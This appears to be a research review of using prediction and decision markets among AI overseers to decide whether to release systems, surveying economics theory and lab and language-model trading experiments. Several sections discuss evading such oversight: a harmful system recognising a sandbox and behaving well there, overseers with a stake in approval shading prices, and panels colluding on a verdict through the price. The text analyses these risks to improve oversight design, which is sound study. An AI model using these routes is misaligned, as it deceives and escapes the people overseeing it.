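Economists have studied this problem mostly in banking. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, describes a regulator who watches the price of a bank's bonds. Suppose traders know the bank is weak. If they sell and the price falls, the regulator guarantees the bank, the bonds recover, and the traders have sold too cheaply. If the price stays high, the regulator doesn't guarantee the bank, and the buyers have paid too much. Siemroth calls this a self-defeating prophecy, because any price that reveals the bank's condition triggers a response that makes the price wrong.

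Let θ be the condition of the bank, i(θ) the regulator's response and f(i) the effect of that response on the asset's value. When random trading is negligible, prices can reveal θ only if

θ + f(i(θ))

takes a different value for every θ. Siemroth illustrates a failure with an example based on the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG. The regulator injects just enough cash to keep the chance of bankruptcy at 1%. Each extra dollar of weakness brings in an extra dollar of cash, so all weak insurers are worth the same and the price can't show how weak any of them is. In this example the failure occurs only if the regulator knows nothing beforehand. With some prior knowledge, the regulator would react to the price more cautiously, and traders could again profit from what they know.

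A decision-maker who repairs programs can create the same problem. If engineers always work on a program until one fault remains, a contract on the number of remaining faults pays 1 whatever the overseers know. A contract on the number of faults before the repairs would avoid this. *When can decision makers learn from financial market prices?* (Siemroth, 2021) shows that some companies' internal prediction markets punish traders for revealing information, and explains how to fix them.

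However, better design may not be enough. *Improving decisions with market information* (Dianat and Siemroth, 2021) tested two designs for a laboratory market in which workers knew the state of a project and a manager had to act on the price. Without advice on how the market was meant to work, the design that was better in theory led to worse decisions. With advice, decisions improved and the two designs did about equally well.

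Acting on the price can also make it less informative without making it useless. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, model many small, risk-averse speculators who trade a firm's shares, and a government that has some evidence of its own. A corrective government supports weak firms, while an amplifying one makes their position worse, for example by closing weak banks. Each speculator trades an amount proportional to

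(expected value − price) / variance of the value.

If a corrective government acts on evidence that speculators can't see, its support offsets part of the risk they face, so they trade more on what they know. If it acts on the price, its support removes no uncertainty, because speculators have already seen the price. They then trade less on what they know, and the price carries less information.

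Suppose a speculator's uncertainty about the firm has the same variance as the error in the government's own evidence. If the government offsets 30% of any weakness its evidence shows, Bond and Goldstein's formula implies that speculators trade 21% more strongly on their information than if the government used only the price. If the government instead makes the weakness 30% worse, they trade 27% less strongly.

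Bond and Goldstein therefore advise a government that takes moderate corrective action to commit in advance to relying on the price less than it will want to after seeing it. Such a government should also keep gathering its own evidence. Publishing that evidence makes the price less informative, but publishing the policy goal makes it more informative. There is a case for relying more on the price when the action is amplifying.

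In a market on how well a system will perform, repairing the system is corrective and restricting it is amplifying, so the right policy depends on what the decision-maker does with the warning. But these effects arise only because the traders are risk-averse, and the overseers may not be. The model also leaves out traders large enough to move the price across a threshold and traders who want the firm rescued for other reasons.

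### Decision markets and randomised decisions

Hanson proposed using markets to choose between actions. In these decision markets, each action has its own conditional market. After trading, the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this can reward a lie. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast needed no correction. If the expert corrects A's forecast to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert expects to earn about 2 (at b = 100). The expert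 loses nothing by lying about B, because the manager cancels the bets on the developer who isn't hired.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm found a similar problem with a single expert. Suppose version A of a program has a 50% chance of working and version B has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, if the expert reports honestly, the decision-maker chooses A and the expert's expected score is −69. If the expert instead says that A has a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B and the expert's expected score rises to −56, because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honesty about the best action if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

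Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best single report if and only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. If an action has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so at least one of them could give the other's report without losing anything. If every action has a chance, the decision-maker can divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. This scales up the score more for unlikely actions, so an expert's expected payment no longer depends on which action it steers the decision-maker towards.

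In the blocking example, the decision-maker could release a random 1% of the systems with a price of 0.3 or more and multiply the payments on those systems by 100, as with random checks. It doesn't need to block systems with lower prices at random, because everyone knows what happens to a blocked system. The overseer that is certain of harm now expects about 229 from moving the price to 0.99, compared with 106 for stopping at 0.29, so it gives the full warning. Without the multiplier, the decision-maker would have to release more than 46% of the systems with a price of 0.3 or more to get the full warning.

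But if the overseers are right about 1,000 dangerous systems, the decision-maker will release about ten of them, and the market maker could lose about 23,000 on each one. A smaller chance of release means fewer disasters but larger payments, and the possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen, Kash and colleagues doubt that real managers would keep a promise to choose at random. An overseer that doubts the promise has the same reason as before to stop at 0.29.

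Their theorem assumes that traders are risk neutral and have no stake in the decision, and it covers only one report at a time. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that randomised decisions give traders the same expected payments as a set of separate prediction markets, so the results on withholding apply here too.

Sealed reports might make deliberate randomness unnecessary. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a mechanism in which people report simultaneously, so none of them knows what the combined forecast will be. Under some technical conditions, this uncertainty gives them strict incentives to be honest, even though a fixed rule determines the decision from their reports. An overseer that sees a danger the others may have missed could then still expect a release and a payment for its forecast. But the overseers would lose the market's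 main advantage over an average, which is that they can learn from one another's trades.

### Replacing the release with a sandboxed test

The decision-maker may be able to pay for forecasts of something other than the real outcome. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) score traders on a proxy, which is evidence related to the outcome but available whatever the decision. In their main design, the decision-maker has a signal of the same kind as the traders' and pays them for predicting it. The decision-maker then uses that signal and the final forecast to choose the best action, and doesn't need to choose at random. In simulations where each signal was right two times in three, software agents learned to do about as well as an ideal forecaster with all the evidence.

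A sandboxed test could serve as the proxy. The decision-maker would test every system after trading closed and pay the overseers according to whether that system misbehaved in the sandbox. Suppose 10% of systems are harmful, and the test catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of safe ones. The market opens at 0.125, the overall chance of a positive test. An overseer that is certain a system is harmful moves the price to 0.80 and expects to earn 119, and a later decision to block the system doesn't affect that payment. The decision-maker has to convert the price p into a chance of harm, which is (p − 0.05)/0.75, so a price of 0.275 means a 30% chance of harm.

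The conversion works only if the overseers' evidence helps them predict the test solely by showing whether the system is harmful. Suppose an overseer discovers that a harmful system can recognise the sandbox and will behave as well there as a safe one. The overseer expects to earn about 3 by moving the price down to 0.05, which the decision-maker reads as no chance of harm, even though this kind of system is the most worrying.

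A sandbox can replace a real release for harms that it reproduces faithfully, such as a crash on unusual input. It is a poor substitute for finding out whether the system behaves differently outside tests. Wang and Pfeiffer also require that whoever supplies the proxy doesn't collude with the traders, so an AI overseer that shares the other overseers' interest in approval should not run the sandbox.

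### Overseers with a stake in the decision

Suppose a system will certainly cause harm, and trading has brought the price to 0.5. One overseer wants the system released, perhaps because it is a copy of the system or has acquired the same goals in training. Moving the price down to 0.29 will cost the overseer 54, so it will do this if it values the release at more than 54.

In an ordinary market, the next informed overseer could earn about 124 by moving the price back up to nearly 1, so the manipulator would in effect be paying others to correct the price. Experimenters have tested this defence in laboratories and in working markets. The blocking rule removes it, because no one earns anything for a correction that takes the price above 0.3. Random releases or a sandbox would restore the reward, but the decision-maker would still need at least one overseer that has the evidence, enough money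 to trade on it and no stake in approval.

Some traders can also change the outcome. An overseer that moves the price from 0.1 to 0.29 gains 106 if harm occurs and loses 24 if it doesn't. If it can influence the system, this difference of 130 gives it an incentive to cause the harm.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses this incentive in a market on whether a company will finish a project on time. The traders are risk averse, start with different beliefs and can each put effort into making the event more or less likely. They work towards the outcomes they have bet on, so much of their effort cancels out. With two equally risk-averse traders, the one betting on the event tries harder when the price is below 0.5. Effort changes the odds, and the same change in odds has a larger effect on that trader's probability estimate, which is the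 closer of the two to 0.5. A market on an unlikely harm could therefore make that harm slightly more likely. Giving the overseers read-only access would remove their most direct way of causing it.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies an extreme case in which the traders themselves decide the outcome. Alice and Bob each have a private signal, 0 or 1. Alice trades first, in a market that opens at 0.5, and Bob may or may not trade after her. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the security pays the average of their votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his signal.

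Suppose Alice raises the price, which commits her to voting 1. If Bob trades, he can either vote 1 as well and push the price to 1, or vote 0, which makes the security pay 0.5, and push the price back to 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the two plans are equally profitable for him when Alice has moved the price to 0.8. He votes 1 if the price is 0.8 or below and 0 if it is higher, so Alice stops at 0.8. Both then vote 1 whatever their signals were, without exchanging a message. With b = 100, Alice earns 47 and Bob earns 22.

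This happens when Bob is likely enough to trade. If he is too unlikely to trade, Alice does better to forecast his honest vote, which makes her price informative. The required probability can be very low. Under a quadratic scoring rule, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, they split the profit whenever he has more than about a 5% chance of trading.

Although the model has only two traders, with equal power over the result, it is a clear warning against letting a panel of AI overseers trade on the verdict it will give. The overseers could agree on a profitable verdict through the price, even if the decision-maker had cut off every other channel between them.

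### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the outcome because people respond to it, which is called performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which change how consumers behave and so change inflation. Proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when outcomes are easier to predict. With b = 100, an honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected logarithmic score of −69, while an honest forecast of 0.02 has one of −10. A forecaster that can influence events therefore has a reason to make them more predictable, whether or not that is good for anyone.

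Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action takes away the forecaster's influence over what happens once the action is fixed. But the forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes, as in Othman and Sandholm's example. Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Forecaster i receives

s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters,

where s is a proper score for the forecasts about the action taken. The payments always add up to zero. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action raises everyone's score, so it gives no forecaster an advantage.

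In Hudson's main result, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, then takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. In the example with two versions of a program, suppose one forecaster lies and says that version A has a 20% chance of working, while the other honestly says 50%. The decision-maker still chooses A, and the liar expects to lose 22 to the honest forecaster. If both lie, the decision-maker chooses B and each gets 0, but either could gain 22 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts about that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

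The decision-maker doesn't have to take bad actions at random, although the design by Chen, Kash and colleagues requires it. Forecasts for rejected actions may be inaccurate, but choosing randomly among the acceptable actions can make those forecasts honest too.

Hudson also trained small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training made the models better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting actions in general, because they learned to influence the simulated decision-maker's choice. The benefit to the decision-maker soon stopped growing. Zero-sum training kept improving both accuracy and benefit, and it removed manipulation that models had already learned.

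The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, whereas a market of overseers exists because each has different evidence. Hudson calls this the main theoretical gap, although the experiments included forecasters that disagreed. Going by the most favourable forecast is also risky in oversight, because if one overseer finds a fault and another misses it, the decision-maker would follow the one that missed it.

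Overseers with a shared interest in approval are a harder problem. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of causing harm, and two overseers that want it released both put the chance at 20%. Their scores are equal, so each receives 0, just as if both had been honest. An honest third overseer would make each of the other two lose 11 on average, but a decision-maker who went by the most favourable forecast would still release the system.

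## Laboratory markets with human traders

The theorems describe traders who draw every inference a price allows. Researchers can't tell from ordinary markets whether real traders do this, because they don't know what evidence each trader has and so can't say what the price should be. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what a security is worth, gives the traders their signals and pays them. The experimenter can then compare the price with the value that the pooled information implies.

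### One certificate or three

Most later experiments build on Plott and Sunder (1983), *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1988. Students in Chicago, Pasadena and Ahmedabad traded certificates in 11 markets, each with 8 or 12 traders and between 7 and 23 trading periods. Each period had a state, X, Y or Z, which determined what the certificates paid. If the state was X, half the traders received the clue "not Y" and the other half received "not Z". None of them knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out by sharing them. They could only trade, using a double auction with no automated market maker, in which buyers and sellers call out prices until someone accepts.

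*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) explains three predictions that Plott and Sunder tested, using a certificate that pays every holder 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory's currency) with equal probability. Under full revelation, the price equals the certificate's true value. If traders rely only on their own clues, the price rises to the highest private estimate. If they are very cautious, they pay no more than the lowest amount their clue leaves possible.

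| True value | Full revelation | Own clues only | Very cautious traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

Full revelation here depends on traders noticing that certain bids are missing. A trader with the clue "not 50" would pay up to 365. If the value is 50, nobody has that clue, so nobody bids between 270 and 365, and an attentive trader can conclude that the value is 50.

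Plott and Sunder ran three versions. In the first, each market had a single certificate that paid different amounts to different traders, and no trader knew what the others would receive. Prices did not reveal the state. On average, traders achieved only 47% of the possible gains from trade, and in one market the price stayed about the same whatever the state was.

Bids in these markets were hard to interpret. In one market, the first group of traders received 70, 130 or 300 francs in states X, Y and Z, the second group 230, 90 or 60, and the third group 100, 160 or 200. The states had probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. A bid of 175 was compatible with every possible clue, because it could come from a trader in the first group who knew that the state wasn't Y (and so expected 199), one in the second group who knew it wasn't Z (179), or one in the third group who knew it wasn't X (188).

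The second version kept the differing payoffs but replaced the single certificate with three, each paying only in its own state. A trader who knew the state wasn't Y now knew the Y certificate was worthless to everyone, and could offer it for sale at almost no risk. In 12 of 18 periods, the first move was such an offer from a trader with the matching clue, compared with about one in five expected by chance. Traders with the other clue could then work out the state. In 15 of the 18 periods, the first move in the true state's certificate was an offer to buy. The traders achieved about 90% of the possible gains.

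The third version again had one certificate, but it paid every trader the same amount, so traders could take a high bid as evidence that the state was one with a high payout. In the final periods of one such market, the average prices were 50, 240 and 489 when the certificate was worth 50, 240 and 490, respectively. Trading also became rarer in later periods, which fits Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, since traders who value a certificate equally have little to trade on except private information.

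The clues had the same form in all three versions, but prices were good only when traders could tell why someone else was buying.

Forsythe and Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, found another way to make bids easier to interpret. They started with the most favourable conditions they could and then tested which ones mattered. Prices revealed the pooled information when the traders had experience and everyone's payoffs were common knowledge, but neither condition was enough alone. Experience alone hadn't seemed to help in Plott and Sunder's markets with one certificate and hidden, differing payoffs either, where more experienced groups tended to do worse, if anything. A decision-maker could meet both conditions fairly easily by publishing the payment rule and letting the overseers practise on programs with known faults.

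### A replication that mostly failed

Only five of Plott and Sunder's markets produced the encouraging results. Corgnet and colleagues ran each of them four more times, with 144 students in 20 sessions. They registered their plan in advance and used an auctioneer who didn't know the correct prices. This time, the full revelation model did not predict prices better than both rival models. Its predictions were, on average, significantly further from the actual prices than predictions that assumed traders use only their own clues.

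An earlier version, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), lists the original and replication prices together. In one of the markets with three certificates, the X certificate was worth 230 francs to the traders who valued it most. The third time the state was X, the certificate traded at an average of 215 francs in the original experiment and 98 in the replication.

Corgnet and colleagues also calculate that a reader who began with even odds that full revelation predicts prices better than the own-clues model should have been 95% sure of it after the original study and only 0.2% sure after the replication. The 0.2% is probably too low, because the calculation considers only an effect as large as the original study implied, and a weaker effect remains possible. Part of the original pattern also survived, as full revelation still better predicted who ended up holding the certificates in the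 markets with three certificates.

Corgnet and colleagues then combined the two helpful features in a new design, with three certificates that each paid every holder the same. They ran eight sessions with 12 new traders in each, and full revelation came closest to the actual prices in all eight. The traders needed practice. In four of the sessions, the Z certificate was worth 525 in state Z and nothing otherwise, and its average price rose from 230 the first time the state was Z to 510 the last time. In the final period the state was X, and the traders' clues together ruled Z out, but the Z certificate still traded at 65, as if Z had a 12% chance.

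Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2019), in *Information aggregation in Arrow–Debreu markets*, used the same combination in a harder test, where all the traders sometimes held identical beliefs about the certificates' value. Prices revealed little in early rounds, but they converged on the true state once the traders had experience, even where individual traders remained uninformed. A price may therefore be informative even if none of the traders could explain it afterwards.

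An ordinary prediction market already has both features, because its Yes and No shares pay every holder the same. The standard contract is therefore a sensible default for AI overseers. But an overseer that also wants the program approved gets an extra benefit from its trades, which the others don't share and may not know about. If several overseers have hidden stakes like this, their market resembles the designs with differing payoffs, even if its contracts are standard.

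### How much private information reaches the price

A price can move in the right direction but not far enough. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated the share of traders' information that prices reflected in many laboratory markets. Prices reflected almost all the public information, which every trader had, but less than half of the private information.

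This kind of measurement is possible only in a laboratory, where an experimenter who knows every signal can work out what someone would forecast from the public information alone and from all the information. The difference between the two forecasts is the contribution of the private signals. Page and Siemroth developed a statistical method that uses records of the signals to estimate how much of the public and private information the price contains.

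In a rough calculation, losing half of the overseers' evidence matters much more when sabotage is rare. Suppose 1% of programs contain sabotage, and four overseers, each independently right 80% of the time, all find signs of it in the same program. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds of sabotage by 256, from 1:99 to 256:99, a probability of 0.72. If the price reflects the 1% base rate in full but only half of the overseers' evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, the odds rise only 16-fold and the price is 0.14. If the starting odds were even, the price would be 0.94 instead of 0.996.

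A market that underuses private evidence is therefore most misleading about rare faults. The decision-maker could correct for this by moving the price further from the base rate, but the right correction depends on how much of the evidence the price already reflects. The decision-maker would have to measure that on programs with known answers.

This result may differ from the success of Corgnet and colleagues' new design because the traders had different information. In the new design, the clues together always identified the state. Corgnet and colleagues point out that Page and Siemroth studied markets where all the private signals together still left some doubt. Overseers' combined information will often leave some doubt too, so Page and Siemroth's estimate may be the better guide to what a decision-maker can expect.

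*Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which releasing a public signal reduced traders' demand for other information. The signal also made prices less informative, mainly because prices reflected it too heavily. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues attribute this overweighting to traders' strategic concerns about pricing. If a decision-maker circulates a preliminary verdict before trading starts, the final price might largely repeat it.

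### A failed market can look normal

Economists often test the efficiency of a real market by checking whether simple trading rules can make money from its past prices. A filter rule, for example, buys after the price has risen by a set amount and sells after it has fallen by that amount. Plott and Sunder applied four rules based on price movements to their markets with one certificate and differing payoffs. None of the four beat buying and holding more often than it lost, so the markets passed a standard test of efficiency even though their prices were far from what the traders' pooled information implied.

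*Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports an even clearer failure, in which prices had no correlation with the true values. Yet the prices weren't very volatile, because each market settled into its own norm.

A decision-maker therefore learns very little about the quality of a price from seeing that it is steady and has no obvious pattern. A better test would be to secretly include some programs with known faults and check whether the price reflects them.

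### Small groups and the order of trading

A panel of overseers may have only three or four members, while many of these laboratory markets had a dozen. In 2010, Healy, Linardi, Lowery and Ledyard compared several methods in groups with few traders. One was an iterated poll, in which everyone states a forecast, sees how the group answered and then revises. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, report that no method in the study did best under all conditions. The poll beat the double auction when the information was complex. This weakens the case for markets, since a decision-maker is likely to have a small group and complicated evidence.

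Plott and Sunder's experiments also provide little evidence about withholding, because at least four traders held each clue, so a trader who waited could lose the profit to another with the same clue. Overseers who have each read a different part of a program face no such competition. A decision-maker could create competition by showing each part to two overseers, but the slower one might then earn too little to justify the work.

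Jian and Sami tested the theory of withholding more directly in 2012, in markets that used a scoring rule. They varied whether the traders' signals were substitutes or complements, and whether traders took turns in a fixed order or traded freely. Prices were more accurate with a fixed order. With a fixed order, traders also delayed more when their signals were complements, as the theory predicts. They didn't bluff more, though in theory they had a reason to.

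Bluffing is harder than waiting, because the trader has to accept a loss now and correctly predict how others will react. The students may have found it too difficult or too risky. An AI system that plans better might bluff, so the lack of bluffing among the students is only weak evidence that AI overseers wouldn't bluff.

### When traders don't know the odds

In Plott and Sunder's markets, traders knew the probability of each state and had trained by guessing draws from a bingo cage. Overseers asked about a new kind of sabotage don't have such probabilities. People in such situations often show ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. Galanis and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion can stop a market from revealing what its traders know, even when the security is separable.

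A trader in their model has a set of priors instead of just one. It chooses the forecast with the highest expected payment under whichever prior is least favourable. Their example is a market on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The security pays 1 if the country votes to leave, and 0 if it votes to stay or if the government cancels the referendum. The first trader knows whether the vote will go ahead. The second knows whether the outcome is a vote to stay, but can't tell a vote to leave from a cancellation. (The two-part program has the same structure, apart from the extra case where neither part has the feature.)

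Suppose the country votes to leave but the market opens at 0. The traders' priors range from one that gives leaving no chance to one that gives all three outcomes the same chance. If the first trader raises the forecast to y, the quadratic scoring rule pays it 2y − y² after a vote to leave and −y² otherwise. Under the prior that gives leaving no chance, any increase would lose money, so the trader stays at 0. It would also forecast 0 if it knew of a cancellation, so the second trader learns nothing from the forecast and stays at 0 for the same reason. The price never moves, although the traders together know that the security is worth 1.

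The disagreement between the priors can be arbitrarily small. Galanis and colleagues also give an example in which every prior allows for every state and the market still gets stuck. The opening price also matters. If the referendum market had opened at 1, the first trader's forecast would have depended on what it knew, and the second trader could have worked out the answer. Whoever sets the opening price can therefore influence the final price without any evidence.

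Galanis and colleagues define a stronger condition that avoids the problem. Let d(E, v) be the forecast that such a trader makes after seeing evidence E when the current forecast is v. A security X is not strongly separable if there are a set of priors and a number v such that

1. X(ω) ≠ v in at least one state ω that some prior considers possible, and
2. d(Πᵢ(ω), v) = v for every trader i and every state ω that some prior considers possible.

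The priors in the set must agree about which signals each trader could receive. If no such set and number exist, the security is strongly separable. This definition is the same as Ostrovsky's, except that it uses the cautious forecast d instead of an ordinary expected value. Every strongly separable security is also separable. Galanis and colleagues prove that ambiguity-averse traders, whether myopic or strategic, are certain to reach the true value only if the security is strongly separable.

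For the referendum, they suggest a security that pays 3 for leaving, 2 for staying and 1 for a cancellation. The first trader's forecast is then between 2 and 3 if the vote goes ahead and 1 if it is cancelled. The second trader can tell these apart whatever the priors or the opening price. The same approach works for the two-part program, with a contract that pays 2 if part A has the feature plus 1 if part B does. As with other coded contracts, the decision-maker has to know who can see what. With three or more states, no security with a varying payoff is strongly separable under every division of the evidence.

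Galanis and colleagues also ran prediction markets with people, using the referendum example, and report that the results confirmed their predictions, including the effect of the opening price. It isn't clear whether AI systems share this aversion. If they do, rare sabotage would be an especially bad case, because nobody knows how common it is and the market would naturally open close to 0. A higher opening price might help, but at b = 100, opening at 0.5 instead of 0.01 raises the subsidy for a program that turns out to be sound from about 1 to 69.

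### Traders with a reason to mislead

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders in a laboratory market an incentive to distort the price. The manipulators did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders compensated by changing the prices they would accept. Galanis and colleagues note that most studies, in the laboratory and in real markets, have found very little evidence of manipulation. These findings support the argument that a manipulator mainly offers profits to whoever corrects the price.

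Corgnet and colleagues list this experiment among several single-certificate experiments with substantial mispricing, so prices may already have been too inaccurate for the manipulators to make them much worse. Veiga and Vorsatz found in 2010 that even a trader with no information can manipulate the price under some conditions.

To compensate for a bias, the other traders must also suspect it and know its direction. If every overseer in a market secretly preferred approval, nobody would be left to compensate for that bias. An experiment with a few manipulators among ordinary traders can't test that case.

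### From students to AI overseers

These experiments show which features of a market help or hurt when the traders stay much the same, and some of these findings should carry over to AI systems. Whoever is trading, identical payoffs and a contract for each answer make trades easier to interpret, while a hidden stake makes them harder. The size of the errors is less likely to carry over, because some errors come from human limits in reasoning about what other people have inferred, and AI traders may have different limits.

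AI overseers would also practise under different conditions. The students improved over a dozen or so periods in which the payoffs and the kinds of clue stayed the same. Overseers could easily practise thousands of times, but the evidence about real programs would be divided differently each time. A trader that has learned what it means when nobody bids above 270 in one market may have learned nothing useful about the next.

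Plott and Sunder's traders could also rely on their clues, because a trader was told "not Y" only when it was true. The experimenter also always announced the correct state at the end. An AI overseer, however, can misread code, and the person who settles the market may make the same mistake.

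## Experiments with AI traders

People in laboratory markets often missed inferences that full revelation requires. AI traders might do better or fail in new ways, and since 2025 several groups have tested language models in such markets. Galanis ran the experiment closest to a market of overseers, in which three language models with private signals traded through an LMSR.

Every market asked whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, namely whether sales had passed 1 million in countries A, B and C. Each was true with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The prompt gave every trader these odds, the rule that linked the facts to the answer, and a list of who knew what. Each trader started with £1,000, b was 100, and the traders took turns in a fixed order. Galanis used four versions:

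| Version | The answer is Yes if | Each trader knows | True facts | Price after each of the first three trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | One fact | A, B, C | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are true | One fact | A, B | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three are true | One fact | A, B, C | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | The two facts the others share with it | A, B, C | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

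The last column shows what happens if each trader makes its best single trade and knows that the others do too. In the easy version, trader 1 knows that A is true, so the answer is Yes unless B and C are both false. Trader 1 therefore moves the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if A were false, so trader 2 can tell that A is true. Trader 2 also knows that B is true, so it moves the price to 1, and trader 3 has nothing to add.

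In the very hard version, trader 1 knows B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B. All three facts are true, so the answer is No, but each trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether the third is true. The traders can still work it out:

1. Trader 1 moves the price to 0.5. If B and C were both false, it would have moved the price to 0, so everyone can now rule that out.
2. Trader 2 leaves the price at 0.5. If C were false, trader 2 would have known from the first trade that B was true. With A also true, that would make exactly two, and trader 2 would have bought until the price was 1.
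3. Trader 3 knows that A and B are true, and can tell from trader 2's inaction that C is true too. It moves the price to 0.

All four securities are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts full revelation in each. The very hard version passes the points test if each trader gets −1 point for seeing two true facts, 4 for seeing one and −10 for seeing none. The total is then 7 when exactly two facts are true and −3, −2 or −30 otherwise.

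The very hard version is a disguised form of the "dirty faces" logic puzzle, in which people work out something about themselves from other people's silence. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but the reasons they gave for their trades suggest that none of them recognised it in the market.

### The first two waves

The first wave ran in January 2026 with eight mostly small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Galanis formed 12 teams, eight with three copies of one model and four with a mix of models. Markets opened at a price of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round. In some markets, traders could comment publicly, and in some they were told to think about future rounds as well as the current one. There were 144 set-ups, and running each with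 all 12 teams gave 1,728 markets. A coding error added 44 more, for a total of 1,772.

In the easy and medium versions, the median market gave the true answer a probability close to 1. That probability fell to about 0.75 in the hard version and to 0.5, no better than chance, in the very hard one.

The average result was much worse, because some markets ended very close to the wrong answer. Traders lost an average of £46 each, when in theory they should have gained £25. Under the LMSR, traders as a group lose money only if the closing price scores worse than the opening price, so a decision-maker would on average have had a better logarithmic score by keeping the opening price, which contained no information. The first two traders lost an average of £58 and £100, while the third made £20.

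Some of these errors came from trading too much. In the transcript of one easy market, the first trader bought until the price was far above 0.75, its own probability for Yes. The next two traders then spent about £500 each on more Yes shares, although trader 2 could gain at most 48 pence and trader 3 less than a penny. The price was already right after the first trade, so a closing price near the truth doesn't prove that the traders pooled their evidence. The answer was always Yes in both the easy and the hard version, so a team that bought too eagerly would have looked well informed. The weaker teams' prices did drift to about 0.75 in both the hard version, where the answer was Yes, and the very hard version, where it was No.

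The prompt's list of choices may have encouraged this. It showed the price after buying 1, 5, 10 or 20 shares, and after buying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the shares the trader could afford. At an opening price of 0.5, the list jumps from 20 shares and a price of 0.55 to 267 shares and a price of 0.94. The trader in the transcript needed about 110 shares. A decision-maker could avoid this problem by letting each overseer state a probability and having software calculate the trade.

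The prompt also required models to state their trade before their reasons and to write nothing else. Models that don't reason before answering therefore had little chance to work through the cases before trading. Better prompts might have produced better prices, especially from the weaker models.

More capable teams made fewer extreme errors. In the very hard version, 30.3% of all first-wave markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, but only 9.0% of those with the four most capable teams did. (These shares are a better guide than the average logarithmic errors that Galanis also reports. The largest recorded error is 34.5, but three traders with £1,000 each can't cause an error above about 31 at b = 100, so rounding has probably exaggerated the worst cases.)

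### What made no detectable difference

Public comments, longer markets and instructions to plan ahead had no detectable effect on accuracy. Theory predicts no effect when prices already reveal everything the traders know, but prices didn't do so in the two harder versions, so accuracy could have improved a lot. If all three traders had truthfully stated their signals, each would have known the answer.

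These results are less certain than the number of markets suggests, because markets with the same team aren't independent tests and there were only 12 teams. Galanis calculated how large an effect would have to be for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For comments, it would have to be 0.8 units of logarithmic error, compared with an average error of 5.2, so a large benefit is unlikely. For instructions to plan ahead, the experiment could have detected an improvement half as large as the error in a typical very hard market, but in a typical hard market it could easily have missed an instruction that removed the error completely.

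The opening price made no detectable difference on average, but the worst of the very hard markets ended further from the truth when they opened closer to it. One possible reason is that the first trade should move a market that opens at 0.3 up to 0.5, and the other traders may have mistaken this rise for good news.

A second wave of 1,728 markets gave the same models feedback from the first wave, but accuracy didn't improve. The feedback consisted of general findings, such as that the third trader earned most and that comments made no difference, along with the traders' scores on an index of model capability. None of it explained how to interpret a price. The students in earlier experiments improved by playing the same market repeatedly and seeing the results, but these models had no such practice.

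The models also had nothing at stake beyond an instruction to maximise profit. Training on real payments could make them better at trading or at exploiting each other.

### Frontier models

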